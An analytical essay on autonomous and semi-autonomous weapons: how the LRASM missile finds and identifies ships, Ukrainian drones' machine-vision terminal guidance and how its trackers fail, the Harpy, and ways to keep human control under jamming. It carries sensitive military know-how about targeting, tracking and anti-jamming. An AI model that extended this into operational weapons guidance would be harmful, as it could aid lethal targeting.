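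The first prototype flew on August 27, 2013. A B-1 bomber released it off southern California, and the missile followed a planned route for about half the distance. It then switched to what DARPA called autonomous guidance, detected a moving, uncrewed 260-foot ship, and hit the intended part of it with an inert warhead.

DARPA mentioned only one target ship. Markoff (2014), in *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, wrote that the missile cut communication with its operators halfway and "decided which of three ships to attack". StrategyPage's *Naval Air* (2013) also reports three ships. By some accounts, the missile detected all three and attacked the one the testers had assigned.

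The missile had to recognize its target if the testers had assigned one; otherwise, it chose a ship itself. One flight is weak evidence of either ability, because a missile that picked a ship at random would hit the assigned one a third of the time. DARPA designed the test to check how the missile flew and how its subsystems and sensors performed, and hitting a ship went beyond the main objectives.

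### Target data and the route out

Official documents only outline how an LRASM attacks. Lockheed Martin, which builds the missile, and BAE Systems, which makes its radio-frequency sensor, have advertised more detail, and some of the rest can be inferred from how such sensors work.

The crew load target data before launch. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a page from the Navy command that buys the missile, says the missile can work with "less-precise target cueing data", so the crew don't need the ship's exact position. The missile also carries a library of enemy ships. These facts don't show what the crew enter for a particular attack, but they presumably supply at least a last known position, a description of the ship and some limits on where to search.

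After launch, the missile uses GPS to fly to what the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) calls an initial point, where its own sensors take over. *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, from DOT&E's fiscal year 2020 report, lists the missile's anti-jam GPS system, radio-frequency sensor and infrared sensor.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to build sensor fusion anti-ship missile* (2024) adds that the missile flies out at medium altitude and can receive updates over a data link. If jamming blocks the updates, the missile continues with the data it has. The article also mentions an onboard radar, but the test office's list doesn't include one. The list is more plausible because a missile that only receives signals is harder to detect.

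### Listening for a warship's radars

The radio-frequency sensor detects signals that ships transmit, especially radar signals. Each type of radar has a characteristic frequency, pulse length and pulse rate. Without an image of the ship, software can compare these values with a library of known radars and match a signal to, for example, an air-defense radar that only one class of destroyer carries.

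The missile can often detect a ship's radar well before the radar detects the missile. The radar's pulse has to reach the missile and return as an echo, so doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its strength. The missile receives the pulse after a one-way trip, so doubling the distance cuts that signal only to a quarter. The missile's shape also reflects little energy back, which weakens the echo further.

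Flying higher also extends the missile's line of sight. At 3,000 meters, its line of sight to a radar on a 30-meter mast is about 250 kilometers, about seven times as long as when it flies just above the waves. This is probably why it flies higher on the way out, although its actual altitude isn't public.

A single measurement gives a radar's direction but not its distance, which is usually found by taking a second bearing from another position. If the missile flies 20 kilometers across the line to the ship and the bearing changes by 11 degrees, the ship is about 100 kilometers away. An error of one degree in that change would shift the estimate by roughly 10 kilometers, so the missile would need more bearings as it got closer. Whether LRASM uses exactly this method is classified, but any sensor that only receives signals needs some way to estimate distance.

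### Avoiding defenses and searching for the ship

The evidence that LRASM can plan a new route around enemy defenses comes mostly from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Gubrud (2015), in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a company video in which the missile, with no human in contact, steers around unexpected threats, searches for a fleet and picks out one ship. The video is promotional, so it shows the capabilities the company wanted to sell but is weak evidence that the missile has them.

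In a February 2015 flight test, the missile avoided an object that testers had placed in its path. Avoiding a warship's radar is harder, because the missile must estimate how far away the radar could detect it. A detour also gives the target more time to move. At 600 miles per hour, an extra 60 miles takes six minutes, during which a 30-knot ship travels 3 nautical miles.

StrategyPage describes a search pattern covering several thousand square kilometers in the 2013 test. DARPA's account mentions neither the pattern nor the area, so the figure is uncertain but plausible. A 30-knot ship could be anywhere in an area of 3,000 square kilometers about 33 minutes after a sensor last located it. A missile flying at 600 miles per hour would cover about 290 nautical miles in that time, close to the range of about 300 that Navy Times (2021) reported. A search area of that size would therefore suit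 a long flight with fresh data at launch, but it would be much too small if the data were already an hour old at launch.

### Identification and the choice of aim point

The test office confirms that the missile's sensors locate and identify the target and guide the missile to it, but doesn't explain what each sensor does. The missile probably uses radar signals to narrow down the candidates at long distance and its infrared sensor to check the ship's shape up close. Requiring both to match would make the missile less likely to attack a merchant ship.

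The infrared check has to be quick. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that the missile drops to just above the waves for its final approach. From a height of 10 meters, the top of a warship appears over the horizon at about 31 kilometers. At 600 miles per hour, the missile covers that distance in less than two minutes. Only the mast is visible at first, so the software can't recognize the whole outline until later, when little time is left to turn toward another ship or break off.

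A warship's crew could switch off its radars, which would leave the missile to rely mainly on the infrared image. But that would also make the missile harder for the crew to detect, which is risky once an attack has begun. The crew could also use a floating decoy that imitates the ship's radar signals, though an infrared sensor should reject a small decoy, at least in clear weather.

The missile's last step is to choose where to hit the ship, because a 1,000-pound warhead does much more damage near the engines or weapons than at the bow. In 2013, it struck what DARPA called the desired location on the ship. The designers presumably store an aim point for each class of ship, which the missile matches to the infrared image. If the missile misidentifies the ship, it may also aim at the wrong part of it.

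### What the flight tests have shown

LRASM entered limited service on the B-1B in late 2018 and on the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighters in November 2019. The test evidence was weak at the time. DOT&E reported that the flight tests had not taken place in realistic operational environments and that fixes for earlier problems had only partly worked. A year later, it reported "multiple hardware and software failures" that the Navy was still addressing.

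These findings concern the original version, LRASM 1.0. The Navy has since upgraded all its missiles to version 1.1, which has newer hardware and software and better targeting, so the old failures aren't a reliable guide to today's missile. But the Navy put version 1.1 into service in November 2023, before completing the operational test DOT&E had expected that year.

Several flights since the first one are public:

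| Date | Launch aircraft | Missiles | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | B-1B | 1 | Received waypoints in flight, then found and hit a moving ship |
| February 2015 | B-1B | 1 | Avoided an object in its path |
| August 2017 | B-1B | 1 | First flight in production form; hit a moving ship |
| March 2024 | F/A-18F | 4 | Attacked a moving target in mild test conditions |
| July 2024 | F/A-18F | 1 | Instrument problems cost testers the data on damage |
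| March 2025 | F/A-18E/F | 7 | Attacked a moving target; detailed results left for a classified report |
| June 2026 | B-2 | At least 1 | Struck a vessel in a sinking exercise |

The seven-missile attack was the most demanding of the Navy's tests of version 1.1 up to that point. DOT&E considered the launch conditions and scenario more realistic than in earlier tests, but described the environmental and threat conditions in the tests so far as "benign". DOT&E didn't have enough data to judge whether the missile was effective.

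Even seven correct hits would leave a lot of doubt about how reliably the missile identifies its target. A missile that chose the wrong ship one time in ten would still get seven right in a row almost half the time, if its errors were independent. The public accounts don't show how many other ships, if any, were near the target. A test with only one ship in view can show that the missile hits what it finds, but not that it can pick the right ship from a group.

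The Navy uses computer simulations for conditions that are difficult to create at sea, such as dense air defenses. But engineers have to check a simulation against real flights, and flights in mild conditions provide little evidence of whether it is accurate in harsh ones. DOT&E recommended more realistic threats in later flights for this reason. It had already identified the unfinished simulation as a problem in its 2020 report.

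No public test result shows how well LRASM finds a ship under heavy jamming. Navy Times called the missile jam resistant, and its antenna and sensors give good reason to expect some resistance. The classified test report, which the test office planned to complete by the end of September 2026, may include such a result.

### Wider use in 2026

Most of the news about LRASM in 2026 concerns which forces and aircraft can use it. D'Urso (2026) reported in *B-2 Spirit Stealth Bomber Employs AGM-158C LRASM in SINKEX* that a June 27 launch in the Philippine Sea revealed that the B-2 could carry the missile. The Air Force also plans to put it on the B-52, according to Newdick (2026) in *B-52 To Get Stealthy AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles*. Bahtić (2026) reported in *US Navy moves forward with F-35C LRASM testing* that the Navy finished the first phase of flight tests with the F-35C in April.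 These tests establish that an aircraft can carry and release the missile safely, but they have little to do with how the missile recognizes a ship.

Australia declared an initial capability with LRASM in September. *Australia Achieves Initial Operational Capability With LRASM and JASSM-ER Missiles* (Satam, 2026) describes official images of an LRASM striking a target ship after being launched from an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft. The US Navy had received its 500th LRASM by early December, according to Dimitratos (2026) on the Greek defense website OnAlert.

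There appears to be no public record of LRASM being used in combat. The land-attack missile it was developed from has been used in combat, including in the 2026 war with Iran, but hitting a building doesn't require finding a moving ship among others.

### The longer-range C-3

The next version, LRASM C-3, is supposed to fly much farther. The test office also lists a larger library of enemy ships and communications beyond the line of sight as main improvements. The Navy planned a land-attack role but dropped it, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026).

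*Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) gives the C-3's range as nearly 1,000 miles. The C-3 would fly more than three times as far as the first version, which has a range of 200 to 300 miles according to the article. The "double" in the headline makes sense only in comparison with the C-2, a 580-mile version that the Navy announced in 2021 but the test office no longer lists.

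The article also reports that machine learning will help the C-3 plan its route, distinguish targets and coordinate attacks with other missiles under jamming. The test office's public descriptions don't mention these functions. They may be real and classified, or the article may be describing what AI could do for missiles in general, as some of its other passages do. Treating them as tested features would be a mistake.

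The longer range makes identification harder because the target has more time to move. Without updates, the missile might have to search more than eight times the area it would after a 300-nautical-mile flight. The Navy decided to add a longer-range link, which suggests that it doesn't expect better onboard software to replace updates completely. If an opponent jams that link, the crew will have to choose between firing from closer range and having the missile search a much larger area.

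The Navy planned for the C-3 to reach early operational capability between July and September 2026. It doesn't appear to have announced whether it met that schedule.

### Autonomous in 2013, semi-autonomous later

In 2013, DARPA described its goal as an "autonomous, precision-guided" missile. NAVAIR now refers to "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms", and BAE Systems' *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) RF Sensor* also calls the guidance semi-autonomous. The change in wording doesn't prove that engineers removed any capability. DARPA may have meant only that the missile could steer without outside help. "Semi-autonomous" has a specific meaning in Pentagon policy, and weapons in that category don't need the senior review required for most autonomous weapons.

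Gubrud, a physicist who supports limits on autonomous weapons, asked officials in December 2013 whether LRASM was autonomous. They didn't answer, but Markoff later confirmed that the Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous.

The case for the Pentagon's label is that a person chooses the ship, or a particular group of ships, before launch. The missile then has to find that target, like the "fire and forget" missiles that Pentagon policy already counts as semi-autonomous. The label would therefore be correct even if the missile compared the chosen ship with 30 others on the way, as long as it was meant to attack only the chosen one.

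Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz defended this approach in an exchange with Gubrud. They wanted to focus on the human's decision and avoid calling what the weapon does a "decision". They pointed out that a German torpedo in the Second World War could home in on the noise of a ship's propellers. If homing alone made a weapon autonomous, autonomous weapons would have existed for about 70 years, and the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing".

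Gubrud replies that matching a ship to a description is itself a decision. The missile approaches an unknown ship, receives imperfect signals, and calculates a score for how well they fit the description. Its designers can set a high threshold for an attack, but if they required certainty, the missile would never hit anything. A person far away has chosen a particular ship, but the missile can act only on the signals it receives. Gubrud argues that if a human's choice of target were enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous, even the Terminator might qualify.

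He proposes to call any weapon autonomous if it operates without further human intervention. He accepts that this would cover many existing homing missiles, and suggests that a treaty could exempt or restrict particular types. But he wants to ban LRASM or, failing that, strictly limit it.

Gubrud is right that the missile makes a judgment that can be wrong, and the label shouldn't hide that. But human pilots make uncertain judgments too, as Argentine pilots did when they fired at radar echoes off the Falklands. His definition also groups a missile that homes in on the only ship in view with one that searches thousands of square kilometers. He can separate them with exemptions, but those would have to draw much the same line his definition was meant to avoid.

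The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is hard to apply to sister ships. Two destroyers of the same class usually carry the same radars and have nearly the same outline. Suppose a crew selects one of them, and both are in the search area when the missile arrives. If the missile's sensors can identify only the class, it may attack whichever ship it finds first. It would still count as semi-autonomous under the definition, because the crew intended to hit a particular ship, but in practice it would be attacking a type of ship within an area. Some receivers can tell individual radars apart by tiny differences in their signals. Whether LRASM's sensor can do this isn't public.

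### The facts that would settle the label

Four facts about the missile would resolve much of the dispute, and the public doesn't have reliable answers to any of them:

- whether the crew must select a particular ship or group, or can enter only a type
- whether the missile gives up when it can't find the selected ship, or goes on to another
- how reliably it distinguishes the selected ship from sister ships and merchant ships
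- whether missiles in a salvo can assign targets to one another after launch

The missile's status under Pentagon policy depends largely on which orders a crew can enter and what the missile does after a failed search. If the software can accept "any destroyer of this class" or switch to a second-choice target by itself, the missile has an autonomous mode. If it can attack only the selected ship or group and otherwise crashes harmlessly, the Pentagon's label is right.

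The policy depends on intent, so error rates wouldn't change how it classifies the missile, but they matter for deciding where a commander can responsibly use it. Gubrud would call the missile autonomous whatever its error rate, because nobody can intervene after the link fails.

Coordination between missiles could make it harder to say whether a person selected the targets. According to Gubrud, Lockheed Martin's video suggests that LRASMs may communicate with one another. If seven missiles divide three selected warships among themselves, a person has still selected the group, but no person has selected a fourth warship that one missile detects and sends another missile to attack.

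A correct answer could also go out of date. BAE Systems has upgraded the software in its LRASM sensor without changing the hardware, according to Naval News' *BAE Systems accelerates delivery of advanced LRASM missile sensors* (2026). The company didn't say that the upgrade affected how the missile selects targets, but a later upgrade could do so without changing the missile's appearance.

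## Drones that complete an attack after the link is jammed

Besides fiber-optic cable, the main countermeasure to jamming in Ukraine is a drone that can steer itself for the last few hundred meters. The pilot finds a target on the video and marks it. Software on the drone then tracks that patch of the image and flies toward it, whether or not the link still works. Engineers call this terminal guidance by machine vision, and it needs little more than a camera and a small computer.

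Pilots want drones that can complete an attack without a link because links tend to fail close to the target. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 meters, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. At 100 kilometers per hour, a drone takes about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 meters. The ground can block the link too. If the pilot's antenna is 3 meters high and 20 kilometers away, a drone over flat land drops below the horizon at a height of about 10 meters, or at a greater height if there is a hill in between.

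American weapons have had terminal guidance for decades (Steckler, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The war in Ukraine made it cheaper and more widely used. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, provides guidance modules for about $300 per drone.

### From the pilot's switch to the impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of a Fourth Law drone whose computer takes over for the last 500 meters to the target. The pilot flew the drone toward a car that an employee was driving, selected the car, and let go of the control stick once the drone had locked on. The drone, which would carry an explosive in combat, then flew itself to the car.

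VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, also helps the pilot get through jamming before locking on to a target. CSIS explains that the pilot's screen shows the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then looks for a target and locks on. If the link still works during the final dive, the pilot can nudge the aim point, for example toward the thinnest armor on a tank.

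*Ukranian Drones*, apparently a repost of The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), describes an attack in which the link failed. A Ukrainian pilot aimed a Bumblebee, an American-designed quadcopter, at a building that earlier drones had missed, then switched on its autonomous guidance. The drone lost its signal on the way down, kept correcting its course and exploded against an outside wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt any Russian soldiers. The method works well on a target like this because a building is large and doesn't move.

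### What the tracker does from frame to frame

Manufacturers don't publish their code, but trackers of this general kind repeat the same few steps for every video frame. When the pilot marks the target, the software saves that patch of the image as a template. In the next frame, perhaps a thirtieth of a second later, it scores how well each patch near the old position matches the template, takes the best match as the target's new position, and passes that to the autopilot. It also updates the template, because the target looks bigger and slightly different as the drone gets closer.

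With a camera 640 pixels wide and a 30-degree field of view, a 6-meter truck grows from about 14 pixels long at 500 meters to 143 pixels long at 50 meters.

The autopilot can intercept a moving truck by turning the drone until the truck stops drifting across the picture, because two objects that approach each other on a constant bearing will collide. This works better than always pointing the drone at the truck, which leaves the drone chasing it from behind.

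The Fourth Law's module splits the work in a similar way. One algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network repeatedly updates the target's outline. The network is useful because it has learned from many examples what vehicles look like, whereas a simple template is only a pattern of pixels.

### How a lock fails

When trees, smoke or a building hide the target, the software can use the target's earlier speed to predict where it will reappear. A truck driving at 60 kilometers per hour covers 33 meters in two seconds, so if it brakes behind the trees, the tracker will search too far down the road. A poor tracker may make a worse error and save the trees as its new template.

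The template can also drift. Each update includes a little of the background, and small errors add up. If the box slid by a tenth of a pixel in the same direction in every frame, its center would be off the 14-pixel truck in less than three seconds, and the drone would hit the road beside the truck.

The most dangerous failure occurs when the tracking software switches to a similar object. If two trucks pass close together, the wrong one may briefly match the template better, and the software then keeps following it. This hardly matters in a military convoy, but on a road that civilians use, the drone may hit a van that nobody selected. Under the Pentagon's rules, the drone would still be semi-autonomous, and the strike would be an unintended engagement.

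When no patch scores well enough, the tracker has lost its lock. The drone can then search a wider area or fly on to the target's last predicted position, but it cannot return control to the pilot while the link is jammed.

At 100 kilometers per hour, a drone covers the last 500 meters in 18 seconds, or 540 frames of video at 30 frames per second. If the errors were independent, a tracker would have to lose the target in no more than about 1 frame in 1,900 to hold it through all 540 frames three times out of four. A pilot who waits until 250 meters to lock on needs the tracker for half as long and gives it a bigger image to start from. But by then the drone may already be within range of a jammer that reaches 300 meters, so the pilot might never get to lock on.

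Accounts differ on how well the drones follow moving vehicles. The makers of VGI-9 and ZIR, another Ukrainian guidance kit, say their kits can follow vehicles moving at up to 80 and 64 kilometers per hour, respectively. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported, probably in 2025, that the drones couldn't hit moving trucks yet. The test near Kyiv shows that at least one model can now follow a car, but it's weak evidence of how the drones would perform on a battlefield, where there may be smoke, trees and several trucks.

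### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

People usually quote Bondar's figures. Frontline operators told her that most missions with small, cheap first-person-view drones succeed 10–15 percent of the time. She estimated that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

Newer figures are scarce. DroneXL (2026) reported a figure from a sales pamphlet that gives the Bumblebee a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent. War on the Rocks cites the developers of the Russian drone Ovod, who put its accuracy at up to 90 percent.

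| Drones | Success rate | Source of the figure | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap first-person-view drones, no terminal guidance | 10–15% | Frontline operators | CSIS, March 2025 |
| The same, with a highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | Frontline operators | CSIS, March 2025 |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Bondar's estimate | CSIS, March 2025 |
| Bumblebee | Over 70% | Sales pamphlet | DroneXL, January 2026 |
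| Ovod (Russian) | Up to 90% | Developers' claim, 2023 | War on the Rocks |

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial in which the same pilots attacked the same kinds of target with the guidance on and off. Seventeen months after Bondar's study, Steckler still relied on her figures, which suggests that nobody had published better ones.

The improvement depends heavily on the pilot. Guidance raises an average pilot's success rate about fivefold, but only about doubles a highly skilled pilot's. If a drone costs $500 and the module another $300, an average pilot with a 15 percent success rate spends about $3,300 per hit without guidance, and about $1,070 with it, at 75 percent. A skilled pilot who succeeds 40 percent of the time without guidance spends $1,250 per hit, so the module saves only about $180. Its main value may be that it lets ordinary soldiers do nearly as well as the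 best pilots. CSIS reports that they can learn to use it in a day or less.

If the 70 to 80 percent figure covers only drones that survived long enough to lock on, and half of all drones fail before that, the rate per launch would be 35 to 40 percent. A hit also may not destroy the target. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily where the armor is thin.

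Individual pilots say that guidance makes a difference. *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, The Gaze's summary of a November 2025 Reuters story, quotes one who hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometers away and said there was "absolutely no way" to do it without the extra guidance. He is probably right, because at that distance the horizon can block the radio link to a low-flying drone.

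Ukraine's purchases are further evidence, though more of demand than of performance. It began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Trench Art, a newsletter, dates large-scale use of the technology on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range, fixed-wing drones to 2026. Its claim that the technology has largely solved the problem of jamming goes too far, because Ukraine's National Guard would then have had little reason to make most of its drones fiber-optic by September 2026.

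### Drones said to choose their own targets

In all the attacks described so far, a person chose the target. Reporters often confuse these with attacks in which the drone chose it, so a headline about a drone that strikes "without an operator" may describe ordinary terminal guidance.

Two Ukrainian reports present drone strikes as autonomous, but neither is good evidence that the drone chose its own target. Kovalenko (2025), summarizing the Financial Times for the website NewsOboz, wrote of AI drones carrying out autonomous strikes on Russian targets without a pilot. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko used a similar headline for Radio Svoboda in October 2026, but the soldier they quote describes software that helps a pilot choose a target by spotting it from a kilometer away and putting a square around it.

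The maker of ZIR told CSIS that its kit recognizes infantry, civilian cars, trucks, tanks and other categories, and can work without communications when loaded with a mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone. This would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition if no operator selected the targets. The account is fair evidence of what the company is trying to build, but it doesn't document any such attack.

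The developers of Russia's Aqua-22 quadcopter claimed in 2023 that it could recognize equipment and people by itself, according to War on the Rocks. Recognizing a soldier does not mean the drone can attack one unprompted, and the developers were promoting their own product. The developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that went into serial production in May 2025, claimed less. It strikes targets after operators have selected them, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. This claim is more believable because developers seldom understate what their product can do.

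The most serious Russian case is the V2U, which Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine can examine wreckage, and both sides' drones have contained Nvidia Jetson computers, which are powerful enough to run recognition software. But finding a computer doesn't show what rule the drone followed before it attacked, and Ukraine has reasons to publicize Russian progress. There is moderate evidence for the hardware but only weak evidence that the drone searches for and selects its own targets.

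A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel didn't establish that any of them had picked out a target and killed someone.

Several people with direct knowledge contradict these claims. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, call sign "Jack", told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that only "task-level autonomy" exists, such as tracking and terminal guidance. The head of The Fourth Law's test team insisted to NPR that humans select the target. In August 2026, Steckler wrote that every uncrewed system still needed at least one pilot.

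This doesn't prove that no drone has chosen its own target. A pilot can launch a drone and let it choose, and companies have reasons to reassure reporters. If a program already draws squares around possible targets for the pilot, an engineer could make it attack the highest-scoring one when the link fails with only a small software change. The wreckage would look the same as if the pilot had marked the target.

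### The Harpy, which chooses among radars

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, which chooses its own targets, in the late 1980s, long before machine vision was cheap. It was designed to attack air-defense radars. A crew launches it from a container on the ground toward an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles there, searches for radar signals that match its stored list, and dives on the source. The crew choose the area and the types of radar, but nobody picks the individual radar. Paul Scharre, in *Army of None*, treats the Harpy as one of the few true autonomous weapons in service, and it would also count as one under the Pentagon's 2023 definition.

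The Harpy needs no link to its crew, so jamming communications does not stop its attack. Its recognition task is also unusually easy, because few civilian objects transmit signals like those of an air-defense radar. Recognizing a military truck with a camera is much harder, because civilian trucks can look similar.

A radar's signal doesn't show who is operating it or what is next to it. In Ukraine, both armies use Soviet-designed air-defense systems such as the S-300 and the Buk, so a weapon that relied only on the type of radar could attack its own side's radars. A crew can also switch off its radar and wait for the Harpy to run out of fuel, though its missiles are of little use while the radar is off.

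The same company later built the Harop, a related weapon with a camera and a link that let an operator watch the video and select the target. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020. The Harpy is strong evidence that militaries will buy a weapon that chooses its own target. Its combat record is much harder to document than the Harop's, so it provides only weak evidence of how often such a weapon chooses correctly.

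### What American programs have adopted

The Pentagon's main attempt to buy such weapons in quantity was Replicator, a program launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds of drones, according to Steckler, a former Army aviation officer. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones used in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

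The Switchblade had already struggled in Ukraine. Steckler attributes this to limited early testing, which left it unprepared for the jamming there. Officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy for the choice of the Switchblade. The program had no budget of its own, so it depended on the military services' money and contracts, and a committee of the services picked the aircraft.

A fiber-optic drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner won the first phase of a competition held by the Pentagon's newer Drone Dominance program, which has more than $1 billion in contracts at stake. The drone, whose cable keeps the pilot in control all the way to the target, scored 99.3 points out of 100, over ten points ahead of the runner-up. The judges also scored ease of use and speed of production, so the result doesn't show that fiber-optic control works better than machine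 vision under jamming.

American companies have done better when they developed their drones in Ukraine. Firms backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, make the Bumblebee, which had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025. They also make the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone that costs about $6,000 and has a range of more than 100 kilometers. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the US Army often uses the Hornet in training exercises. Ukrainian crews, however, have most of the combat experience.

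The American military itself has had faster success with the LUCAS, a one-way attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed. Its small manufacturer won a contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. This is good evidence that the United States can field a cheap drone quickly, but little evidence about whether the drone can recognize a target.

Better software may not fit on the cheapest drones for some time. The best recognition models that can run on a small onboard computer perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, according to Steckler, and more sensors or computing power add weight and require a bigger battery. He thinks the Army could end up with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

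### The autonomy that combat has produced

Combat in Ukraine has produced drones that fly by themselves. Some Ukrainian long-range drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints past Russian air defenses, comparing the camera's view with stored maps. A drone that can fly by itself can't necessarily complete an attack by itself. In early 2025, operators still flew the final approach of the Lyutyi, one of the most successful of these drones, mainly by hand.

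It has also produced large numbers of low-cost drones that can finish an attack on a target a person chose. Manufacturers, pilots and outside observers on both sides of the front all describe this ability, so it is not in doubt, although the exact hit rates are.

There is no comparably good evidence of drones choosing their own ground targets. Jamming alone has not made such drones necessary, since a pilot can usually pick a target before the link is lost. The front is also a bad place to let a machine choose targets, because both armies drive similar vehicles, burned-out wrecks stand beside working ones, and each side uses decoys such as inflatable tanks.

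That step is more likely in the air. The Lowdown Blog (2026), in a reposted news story, reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November, and that with more autonomy they could launch as soon as a radar detected an attack. The Fourth Law wants to post sentry drones in front of a trench that would take off and ram incoming attack drones. These plans resemble Robert Work's exception for missile defense more than his case for weapons that attack out of contact, because the targets carry no people and arrive too fast for a tired soldier to handle, whether or not the links work.

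## Ways to keep a human decision when links are jammed

There are several acceptable alternatives to letting a jammed weapon act alone, although the argument from lost communications depends on there being none. Some keep a pilot in control until impact. Others rely much less on the link because a supervisor only approves or rejects the attack, or because a person makes the decision before launch.

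### Radios that are harder to jam

A frequency-hopping radio changes channel many times a second, in an order that the transmitter and receiver both calculate from a secret key. A jamming crew that can't predict the order has to spread its power over every channel. With 100 channels, this weakens the jamming on each one by 20 dB.

A more sophisticated jammer detects each hop and then transmits on that channel, but its signal may arrive too late. At 100,000 hops a second, each hop lasts 10 microseconds, and a radio signal travels 3 kilometers in that time. If the path from the operator to the jammer and on to the drone is more than 3 kilometers longer than the direct path, the drone's radio has already changed channel when the jamming arrives. This kind of jammer can work well against slower hopping.

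Narrow beams also make a link harder to jam. The operator's antenna concentrates its power on the drone, and the drone's antenna picks up little from any direction but the operator's. A drone flying toward the enemy often has its operator behind it and the jammers ahead, so its antenna can point away from the jammers. But the antennas have to stay pointed at each other as the drone turns, and a cheap drone has little room for an antenna that can steer its beam.

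Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that the newest American fighters already use links that are hard to detect or intercept inside enemy airspace, though these links have limited range and bandwidth. DARPA looked for better ones in its C2E program, described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for C2E electronic warfare program* (2014). An operator with a good link of this kind still makes every decision, but a powerful enough jammer close to the drone can overwhelm the link.

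### Relays and nearby crews

A shorter link is much harder to jam, according to the jamming-to-signal formula. Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office behind several drone and missile projects, told Scharre that he expected jamming, but not "everywhere, all the time". He contrasted a link over 1,000 miles with one between two missiles flying 300 meters apart. The signal on the shorter link arrives about 29 million times stronger, assuming equal radios in free space.

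Neither missile has a person on board, however, so messages still have to reach a person elsewhere. Relays can pass them along, and in a mesh network every drone can act as a relay, so messages can take another route if one drone is lost. If each hop covers 20 kilometers under jamming, an operator 200 kilometers away needs nine relays. If each of the ten hops works 95 percent of the time, the whole chain works only 60 percent of the time. A backup for every hop would raise that to about 98 percent if failures were independent, but one strong jammer may well block both a hop and its backup. Relays also require extra aircraft, and an opponent can find them by their transmissions. The slowest hop determines whether the operator gets video or only a still picture.

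The person making the decision can also move closer to the weapons. Scharre describes DARPA drawings in which relay drones connect a group of attack drones to a crewed aircraft some way back from the fighting. On land, the Army has tested robotic combat vehicles whose gunner and driver sit elsewhere, possibly in an armored vehicle a few hundred meters behind, according to Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* (2020).

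A nearby crew can approve each strike and often watch it happen. This option probably has the most serious drawback, because it endangers the people uncrewed weapons were meant to protect. It also fails if enemy missiles keep crewed aircraft hundreds of kilometers away. Even within range, a fighter pilot under attack may have no time to study pictures from four drones.

### Fiber-optic control

A fiber-optic drone carries its cable spooled in a tube underneath, and the cable unwinds in flight, according to 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber-optic cable* (2026). The pilot gets clear video and can call off the attack until the last moment, so this option keeps more human control than any other.

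The range of fiber-optic drones has grown quickly. United24 Media's *Can fiber optic drones be stopped* lists drones with cables from 5 kilometers to 40 or 50. Serhii Lavrentiev, a Ukrainian drone operator, said in May 2026 that Russian forces in the Kharkiv region had gone from 20- or 30-kilometer spools in 2025 to 50-kilometer ones. He also said that 90 percent of their attack drones there were fiber-optic (Gwara Media, *Russians expand area for using fiber-optic drones in Kharkiv oblast in 2026*, 2026). In October 2025, the Institute for the Study of War cited a Ukrainian brigade in the same area that still saw mostly radio-controlled drones, because Russia lacked trained operators. Each account comes from one unit, so the change may be smaller than it looks, but Ukraine's National Guard made a similar switch.

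The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says Russian fiber-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region unsustainable before its troops withdrew in March 2025.

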